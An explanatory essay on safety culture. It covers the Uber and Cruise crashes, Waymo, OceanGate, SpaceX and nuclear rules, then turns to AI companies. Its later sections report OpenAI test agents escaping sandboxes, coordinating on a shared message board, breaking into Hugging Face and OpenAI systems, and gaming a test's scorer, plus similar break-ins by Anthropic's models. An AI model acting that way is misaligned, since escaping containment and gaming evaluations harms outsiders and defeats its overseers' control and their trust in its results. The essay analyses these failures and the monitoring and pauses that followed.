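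The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. By then, the car could not stop in time within the braking limits Uber had set. Hard braking might still have made the impact less severe, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard for that purpose alone and relied on the operator instead. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. The two systems' radars interfered with each other, a problem Uber and Volvo solved after the crash.

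The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber said a new tablet made the work simple enough for one person and the change let it run more cars. Fortune reports that Cruise was still using two in each car.

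Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. When it did look, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported.

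Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. At the death rate for American roads that Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary traffic would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of a death over that distance. This suggests that Uber's testing was more dangerous than ordinary driving, but one death isn't enough to prove it. Several companies were also testing cars, which raised the chance that at least one of them would have an early death.

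Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two operators in each car and an alarm that sounded if the driver looked away. It also set up a separate safety department, hired an aviation safety specialist and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In a simulation of the crash, software Uber had ready by September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

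So a technology company could learn safer habits within a year. But Uber could have taken many of these precautions before the crash, and it had used two operators until a few months earlier. It had also found 18 people using their phones and had not taken this as a warning that others might be doing the same.

### Where Uber's staff and customers went

In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more about the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December, it agreed to hand its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up run by veterans of Google, Tesla and Uber. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received about a quarter of the combined company. Most of the engineers kept their jobs. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025, and Uber's customers can now order a Waymo car through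 its app in several cities.

Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, so it bore some of the cost, but its engineers kept their skills and it kept its place in the market.

Some rivals did become more careful. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads after the crash. In 2019, Ford, GM and Toyota joined a new industry group, which published voluntary advice on choosing, training and supervising test drivers. The NTSB wanted the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to make companies submit safety assessments before testing, and to evaluate those assessments. Instead, in 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes. This rule helps it learn from accidents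 but doesn't require companies to show beforehand that their cars are ready.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Fortune reports that the software had wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision. The woman survived with serious injuries.

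Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Here, pulling over made the accident worse, because the car could not recognise that someone was underneath it.

Cruise, which was 80 per cent owned by GM, briefed officials the next day. Its staff tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but poor internet connections kept interrupting it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that nobody from the company pointed out what the officials might have missed. The engineer Dan Luu writes in his published notes on the investigation that this happened in three meetings. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the accident, so they talked about the other driver and left out the dragging.

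Quinn Emanuel, a firm hired by Cruise, concluded that the company had not meant to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated work and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted sending NHTSA a false report intended to influence the agency's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

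Other penalties brought the total to about $2.1 million. GM lost at least $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, or more than $7 million a day, so the fines alone gave it little reason to be careful. Losing its California permit hurt Cruise far more. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and Carscoops reports that nine senior figures left and that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident may not have been its only reason.

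GM moved some of Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars and laid off about half of the remaining staff. Kyle Vogt, who had resigned as Cruise's chief executive, started a company that makes household robots, and investors valued it at about $2 billion in 2025. The investors evidently either did not hold Cruise's collapse against him or thought his experience outweighed it.

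Waymo was already driving in San Francisco and took over much of the market Cruise had hoped to win. Because California decided who could stay on the road, a more careful company replaced a less careful one. People who argue that "someone else will" expect the opposite. Not every company became more open after what happened to Cruise. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions from the public.

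### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and still shares a parent company with Google. Early on, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways as long as someone paid attention. Cameras inside the cars recorded some employees using their phones and one asleep. Google gave up on that product in about 2013 and decided to build a car that needed no human supervision. Uber later had similar evidence from its own cameras but kept relying on one person to pay attention.

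Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 but did not open one to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and by the time of its accident was operating or testing in several other cities, including Houston, Dallas and Miami. Waymo could afford to wait because Google's profits paid for most of its first decade. A start-up with eighteen months of funding left might have made the same choices as Uber, even with sensible engineers.

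In a peer-reviewed comparison, Waymo's own researchers estimated that over 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 85 per cent rarer. The researchers had to estimate how often people crash without reporting it. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found large falls in injury claims. These results are strong evidence of fewer injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance.

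Averages can also hide a new kind of danger. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, including several times after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. No child was hurt, so Waymo's injury figures would not show the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, which for a fault like this means updating their software. It had already issued recalls after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains across roads.

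In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

One software update can improve every Waymo car at once, while what a human driver learns helps mainly that driver. Because the cars share software, thousands of them can also make the same mistake around a school bus. So far Waymo has found its faults while the harm was small, but it still tests its cars among people who never agreed to take part.

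### OceanGate's submersible

OceanGate resembled a start-up more in its ambitions than in its technology. Stockton Rush founded the company to take paying customers to the deep ocean, and he thought the rules for submersibles held back innovation. On 18 June 2023, OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

Deep-diving submersibles usually have steel or titanium hulls, often spherical, but Titan's was mostly a carbon-fibre cylinder. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable and describes how OceanGate avoided outside checks. One of its earlier submersibles had been through classification, in which an independent body checks a vessel's design and construction against that body's rules. OceanGate asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas but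 dropped the plan after learning that the authorities there required classification. It called its passengers "mission specialists" to avoid American rules on carrying passengers for hire. A member of the Coast Guard Reserve who worked at OceanGate warned Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal. He testified that Rush said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard became a problem.

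OceanGate's director of operations inspected the first hull in January 2018 and raised safety concerns, and the company fired him soon afterwards. In 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking on a test dive and warned Rush that a defect could spread. The director of engineering then refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition. Staff found a large crack in the hull, which OceanGate eventually scrapped, and Rush fired the director of engineering.

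OceanGate built a second hull with a different manufacturing method. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, it tested the new hull four times in a pressure tank, at pressures similar to or higher than those at the Titanic wreck. Normal practice would have been to put full-size hulls through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate therefore knew that the hull could survive a few deep dives, but it did not know how many.

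OceanGate nevertheless presented past dives as proof of safety. Titan had made 88 dives by OceanGate's count, including the last, but 49 of them used the scrapped hull. The hull that imploded had made only 38 dives before the accident. Its test dives at sea had gone no deeper than 170 metres before it carried customers towards the Titanic, which lies at about 3,800 metres.

Even an honest count of successful dives would have misled people. The rule of three doesn't apply to a hull that each deep dive may damage further, because a long run of successes could bring it closer to breaking. The Canadian investigators calculated that if the whole cylinder was as weak as their weakest sample, it could have used up more than 82 per cent of its life before the final dive.

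OceanGate had a warning in July 2022, when people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced. On a dive four days later, the company's sensors recorded a change in how the hull bent under pressure, but nobody took the hull apart to look for damage. A contractor who raised safety concerns remembered a director replying that "we're innovative and we're cowboys". The NTSB (2025) criticises OceanGate's analysis of the sensor data, and DW reports the agency's finding that the company did not know Titan needed to come out of service immediately.

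OceanGate was also short of money. Rush lent the company $1.85 million in a year, and it asked employees to go without pay for a while. Titan and its launching equipment were worth about $4.2 million, but OceanGate left the submersible outdoors in Newfoundland for the winter and did not take up an offer of a protective cover for $1,750.

The judgment-proof problem doesn't fully explain Rush's behaviour. He was usually on board, so he could not have left the worst of the loss to other people, and he seems to have believed his hull was safe. The Canadian investigators attribute OceanGate's failures partly to groupthink and to one man's power over a small company, while the Coast Guard puts more weight on Rush's own choices. The two accounts are compatible. Many people disagreed with Rush at first, but by 2023 most of the experts had left, and he had not replaced the last director of engineering,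 who might have stopped the dive.

Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived, according to Michigan Public (2025), and OceanGate has closed. No rival adopted its carbon-fibre design. The Canadian investigators found no other crewed deep-diving submersible with carbon fibre in its hull. Most operators had kept to voluntary classification and had a strong safety record, so OceanGate shows more about what one reckless company can do outside the rules than about how its industry behaves.

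### Why SpaceX can blow up rockets

SpaceX has an impatient founder and a habit of breaking things, and it builds the world's most heavily used rocket. The company's first three launches, between 2006 and 2008, all failed, and the fourth reached orbit. Elon Musk has said the company could not have afforded a fourth failure.

SpaceX often learns about a rocket by flying an early version before its engineers have solved every problem. They fit it with sensors, launch it without a crew, find out what breaks and change the next one. While SpaceX was working out how to land its Falcon 9 boosters, several crashed into the sea or onto floating platforms. Most of those boosters had already launched a satellite for a paying customer, so a failed landing cost little beyond hardware that other companies threw away after every flight.

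This is close to the software method and works for similar reasons. The engineers get data within seconds, nobody is on board, and an empty stretch of ocean limits the damage. SpaceX can't repair a rocket that has exploded, but it can build another.

SpaceX could not use the method on astronauts. In 2014, NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry crews to the International Space Station, and required that the estimated chance of losing a crew be no higher than 1 in 270 per mission. NASA's engineers reviewed the designs and test results in detail. SpaceX had to settle on one version of Falcon 9 and fly it seven times before putting people on it, so that the flight record would be for the same version the astronauts would use.

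NASA's advisers particularly disliked SpaceX's plan to load fuel with the crew on board, because a Falcon 9 had exploded during fuelling in 2016. SpaceX redesigned the tanks involved in that explosion and demonstrated the procedure repeatedly before NASA accepted it. In April 2019, a SpaceX crew capsule exploded during a ground test with nobody inside. Engineers traced the fault to a leaking valve and replaced that type of valve with a seal that bursts open under pressure. Two astronauts flew in the next version of the capsule in May 2020.

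By the end of 2025, Falcon 9 had flown more than 550 times. Two of those flights failed outright, in 2015 and 2024, and another rocket exploded on the ground in 2016. The crew capsule had carried people 19 times without a death. By the rule of three, those 19 flights alone could not rule out a risk of a fatal accident as high as about 15 per cent per flight, but the real risk looks far lower given Falcon 9's much longer record.

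Boeing had decades of experience with spacecraft and a larger contract than SpaceX, but its Starliner capsule did worse. Software errors kept it from reaching the space station on its first uncrewed flight in 2019. When it first carried astronauts in 2024, several thrusters failed, so NASA brought the capsule home empty and the crew returned in a SpaceX capsule. Experience in a dangerous field doesn't guarantee better results than a newcomer's fast testing, at least when the same demanding customer checks both companies' work.

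SpaceX's method is harder to justify when the debris reaches other people. The company's much larger rocket, Starship, first flew in April 2023. The engines tore up the concrete launch pad, throwing chunks across the surrounding land and dust over a town several miles away. The destruct system also took much longer than expected to break up the rocket. The FAA kept Starship grounded until SpaceX made a long list of changes.

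In January 2025, another Starship broke up and dropped debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands in the Caribbean, damaging a car. Controllers had to turn aircraft away from the area, and some pilots were running short of fuel. According to FAA records, three aircraft carrying about 450 people had been in danger. The next Starship broke up in March and disrupted about 240 flights. The FAA nearly doubled the area it closed to aircraft for the following launch.

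The passengers had not agreed to take part in a test and gained nothing from its data. Nobody died, and the chance that debris would hit any one aircraft was small, but losing a full airliner would be far worse than losing an empty rocket. SpaceX flew Starship successfully in August and October 2025, so the method may produce another reliable rocket. Whether the testing is safe enough depends on where debris falls and how well the FAA clears the airspace.

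### AI's demand for power and the nuclear rules

AI companies are also affecting the safety rules of the nuclear industry, because their data centres need a lot of electricity. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner, Constellation, reopened it. Google, Amazon and Meta have made agreements involving new reactors. Sam Altman chaired the reactor start-up Oklo until 2025. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's first application in 2022 because it lacked information about possible accidents and safety systems.

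In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, citing AI as one reason to expand nuclear power. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk. A companion order made it easier for companies to build test reactors under the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. The department later cut hundreds of pages from its own safety and security requirements for these reactors. In June, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, publicly citing only his authority to do so.

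Critics object first to the loss of independence. The president has already removed a commissioner, and a reviewer who finds a problem in month seventeen may have to choose between missing the deadline and approving a reactor she doubts. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that new designs need more scrutiny because nobody has run them commercially. He has criticised TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming for using liquid sodium, which can catch fire, and for lacking a thick containment building like the one at Three Mile Island.

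The companies reply that the old process was slow without being proportionately safer. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor, and the NRC charges companies by the hour to review their work. Many new reactors hold less radioactive material than the old ones, and their designers expect them to cool themselves without pumps or operators. In response to Lyman, TerraPower says its reactor runs at low pressure and has several other barriers against a release. Replacing a coal plant with a reactor several years sooner may also save many lives, because common estimates attribute hundreds of times as many deaths to coal as to nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

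The industry's argument is strongest for paperwork that never changes a design. NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's construction plans in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule, which suggests that a careful review can be faster than it used to be. The argument is less convincing as a reason to weaken the NRC. Hausman warned that her results depended on a strong regulator, and a start-up with one unproven reactor and little money would have less to lose than the owners she studied.

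Microsoft's agreement carries less of this risk than the start-ups' plans. The reactor it wants to reopen ran for decades, and its owner has a large fleet to protect and belongs to INPO. A new company with a new design has no operating record to show the NRC, so the quality of the review matters more.

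## How have AI companies decided when safety and speed conflicted?

An American AI company mostly decides for itself when a model is safe enough to train, test or sell, whereas a nuclear start-up needs the NRC's permission to run a commercial reactor. The AI company's habits therefore have more influence on the result.

OpenAI's best-known practice is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and using what it learns from each one to make the next safer. In a statement thezvi quotes, the company says this also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI.

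The argument that gradual release gives people time to adapt applies even if OpenAI finds no faults in its models. A teacher who saw a weak chatbot one year could change how she assigned essays before a better one arrived. If OpenAI had kept its models secret for five years and then released the best one, she would have had no time to prepare.

In this statement, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He said OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing the model in stages and sharing what it learned at each one. He also thought the statement pushed the company towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. NASA's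 managers had put a similar burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch.

### A safety manager's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, thinks iterative deployment suited chatbots better than systems that act in the world. He helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The essay's main claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

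OpenAI could accept that failures will happen, since its method is to find and fix them. The claim about scale is more serious. In an invented example, a company has four failures in its first year, each costing $1 million. It learns enough to halve the number of failures each year, but the cost per failure quadruples because its systems can do more. Its annual losses rise from $4 million to $8 million to $16 million, even though its managers can truthfully report that failures are becoming rarer.

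Robinson described his colleagues as smart and hard-working, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). But he thought they lacked experience with dangerous technology and that their success had made them too confident. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

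He called for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also said that before companies build much more capable systems, researchers should develop the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

The second request is much harder to meet. A reactor engineer hired next month could teach a company how to review a design or run a drill, but not how to make an AI model reliable. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, Robinson thinks AI's abilities are advancing faster than research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with people's goals and values.

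Robinson also argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. If he is right, AI companies should be more careful than reactor owners. But his comparison leaves out how likely each event is, and experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control.

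OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It said it was also tightening the security of its research systems, working with more outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

Robinson's account is valuable because he saw OpenAI's safety work from the inside, but people who leave a company over safety have more reason to write essays than those who are content to stay. Gizmodo also lists the departures of Jan Leike in May 2024, Brundage that October, Andrea Vallone about a year later, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. These departures could reflect a poor safety culture or a young industry where people often change jobs. Either way, they make it harder for a company to build up the experience Robinson thinks it lacks. He was already among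 OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

### What OpenAI knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a program that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. OpenAI had given these agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and searched for answers to the test.

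The dates in the table come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages through an internal server and used it to reach the internet. | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. |
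| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and the message board. They advised that stopping the test was not required. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the server crash. | Responders found the intrusion, took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew about. |
| 7–8 July | Agents found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
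| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. |
| 16–17 July | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data. |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | A new alert led staff to the agents. OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July. |

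The internal team saw the first signs about eight weeks before OpenAI realised its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The warnings also did not reach the people directing the response. Staff knew about the message board in late May, and responders found it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. Those leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised server. Their staff removed a shared password, closed the known routes and reported a flaw to the server software's developer, which were reasonable steps for a software fault.

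But the agents had also developed a tendency to look for any way around an obstacle and to share what they found. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks the first message board existed. Rebuilding the server deleted the board but didn't change this tendency, and the agents had a new board a day after the tests restarted.

The on-call staff may have had an understandable reason for letting the test continue in June. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about hostile activity could easily have looked like the test working as planned. The alert was also the best opportunity to prevent the attack, since it came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI described the staff's advice in its technical report but left it out of its shorter public account.

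### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI deliberately turned off many safeguards for the test because a model that refuses to attack software will score badly even if it is highly skilled. OpenAI needed to know what its models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them.

Monitoring, by contrast, doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags signs of bad behaviour. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so an earlier version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which the on-call staff had not done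 in June.

The test itself made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks may have had no solution, but agents rarely gave up on them. During the attack, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer but kept going because they had read online that the scoring would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

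After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This gives some support to iterative deployment, since OpenAI had built those protections for products that millions of people use. But OpenAI had used weaker protections when testing a more dangerous model internally than it used for its customers.

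The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Staged release can't prevent harm that a model causes from inside the company, so the incident is poor evidence about whether staged release works for chatbots. It is better evidence about whether OpenAI acts on warnings. OpenAI's case for learning as it goes rests on the assumption that small problems will come before large ones. They did here, and people noticed them, but the tests continued.

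The agents' failures were also linked. OpenAI had run the agents in separate sandboxes, so none should have been able to learn from another's escape. But they all used the same server, so each could build on what the others had discovered. Some refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but enough continued for the attack to succeed.

### Who investigated, and what OpenAI changed

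OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheat.

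The investigators studied the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, which leaves out the first sighting in May and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The period includes the advice of 27 June, but they examined what the agents did, not why staff let them continue. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main technical findings, and OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI to explain its own decisions. An NTSB investigator would have interviewed the on-call staff and published what they said. To OpenAI's credit, it disclosed several embarrassing facts that outsiders would have struggled to find.

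OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The new rules suggest that some of this was unclear in June. The company now requires its reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and it has put more barriers between its research systems and the internet.

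The most important change may be that responders should pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. However, the rule applies only if the monitors class an alert as severe enough, and an alert about suspicious network traffic during a hacking test might not have qualified.

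Shutting down the model took OpenAI longer than 30 minutes. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI slowed down after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment work, and said the delays to its research were costly. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, two days after it published its reports.

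On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around the controls on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The August improvements had not prevented the incident, but OpenAI responded much faster than it had to the signs in May.

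At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This is the best evidence against Robinson's account, since OpenAI dropped a product over test results instead of waiting for customers to find the problem. OpenAI had already begun selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less than it would have by withholding its only good model.

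Anthropic had a similar failure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the first in April. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so agents meant to attack practice targets could reach real ones. A month later, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These incidents make it harder to attribute the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's culture alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, but Anthropic also ran tests that let dangerous models reach outsiders. Both companies may have inherited the same habits, or sealing off a skilled AI agent may be harder than either expected, or both. Either explanation is a reason for a company to check its sandboxes before it gives a stronger model a harder test.

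All of these pauses were also fairly short or limited to certain kinds of work. Two weeks is a long time for an AI company that expects a rival to release a model next month, but regulators grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months. A pause's length alone is a poor measure of caution, because a company could fix a simple fault in a day. A better measure would be whether the company sets conditions for restarting before it knows how long they will take to meet. OpenAI did this in September when it made the restart depend on its safeguards rather than on a date, although OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough to restart.

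### Grades from outside

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, graded eight AI companies on safety. A panel of outside experts scored them in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five got above a D. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of future systems that could threaten humanity.

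The two companies with the highest grades were the ones whose models broke into other organisations a few months later. Their grades may still have been fair. A company that publishes more about its safety work gives graders more to reward and also makes its failures easier to find. But graders who work from published policies can't see whether anyone has switched on the monitors for a particular test. The institute also has a view on how AI companies should behave, which presumably influenced its choice of questions.

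### Are the companies drifting or learning?

Barkett and colleagues think the organisational problems they found behind earlier disasters are now present at AI companies. They describe four mechanisms, all of which can operate while everyone follows the rules:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
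- False assurance from past success leads people to treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because different teams do different jobs.
- Independent oversight weakens as overseers come to rely on the companies they oversee. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, and most of the expertise needed to check them is inside the companies.

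They argue that each historical disaster illustrates one of these mechanisms especially well, while AI companies have all four. NASA and Boeing also had established procedures to drift away from, whereas the AI industry is new and lacks mature standards, so whatever companies already do can become the standard.

The attack on Hugging Face closely fits the idea of structural secrecy, because one group of employees knew about the message board and another led the response without understanding it. Production pressure is harder to identify. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model, so its staff had no launch date for it, although they may still have felt pressure to finish the tests.

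Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning honestly under difficult conditions. For example, a safety researcher may resign because standards are slipping, or because she disagrees with a reasonable decision. A company may rewrite its policy because the old one got in the way, or because experience showed that it didn't work. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that this knowledge is enough.

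They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. If companies are learning, they should revise their safety policies after new information about safety, and the requirements should become clearer or stricter. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive. Researchers could test this by coding every published revision and comparing its date with the dates of incidents and rival releases.

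The table tries a rough version on six decisions, including pauses and a cancelled release as well as written policies:

| Date | Decision | What it followed or referred to | Which account it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. | Competitors | Drift |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. | Competitors | Drift |
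| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and required more monitoring. | The attack on Hugging Face | Learning |
| August 2026 | Anthropic paused its riskier training. | Break-ins by its own models | Learning |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training with tools. | An agent's escape | Learning |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. | Its own safety tests | Learning |

Four of the six decisions in the table fit learning and two fit drift, but six decisions are too few to settle much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learning company makes 80 per cent of its changes in response to safety information and a drifting company makes 40 per cent. The probability that four particular changes out of six are responses to safety information and the other two are not is 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or about 0.016, for the learning company and 0.4⁴ × 0.6², or about 0.009, for the drifting one. The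 table would therefore favour learning by less than two to one, while sixty decisions in the same proportions would favour it by about 300 to one.

The six decisions are also the ones that attracted attention. Both of the changes that fit drift loosened a written policy, and the looser version will apply until someone changes it again. Three of the four decisions that fit learning were pauses, which can end without a policy change. On the strict version of the test, which looks only at published policies, the evidence here favours drift.

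The timing of a decision can also mislead readers about a company's motives. By September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed, so a pause could improve OpenAI's reputation as well as its safety. A policy that responds to competitors can also have a good safety reason, as OpenAI's clause about rivals may have in the case of misuse.

The test has a more basic gap, because it counts only the changes that companies make. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had new safety information and left the company's own test running. That decision would not appear in any history of policy revisions, but it is closer than anything in the table to NASA's decision to keep flying shuttles after some came back with burned seals. To count such decisions, researchers would need companies' internal records of alerts, including those that led to no action.

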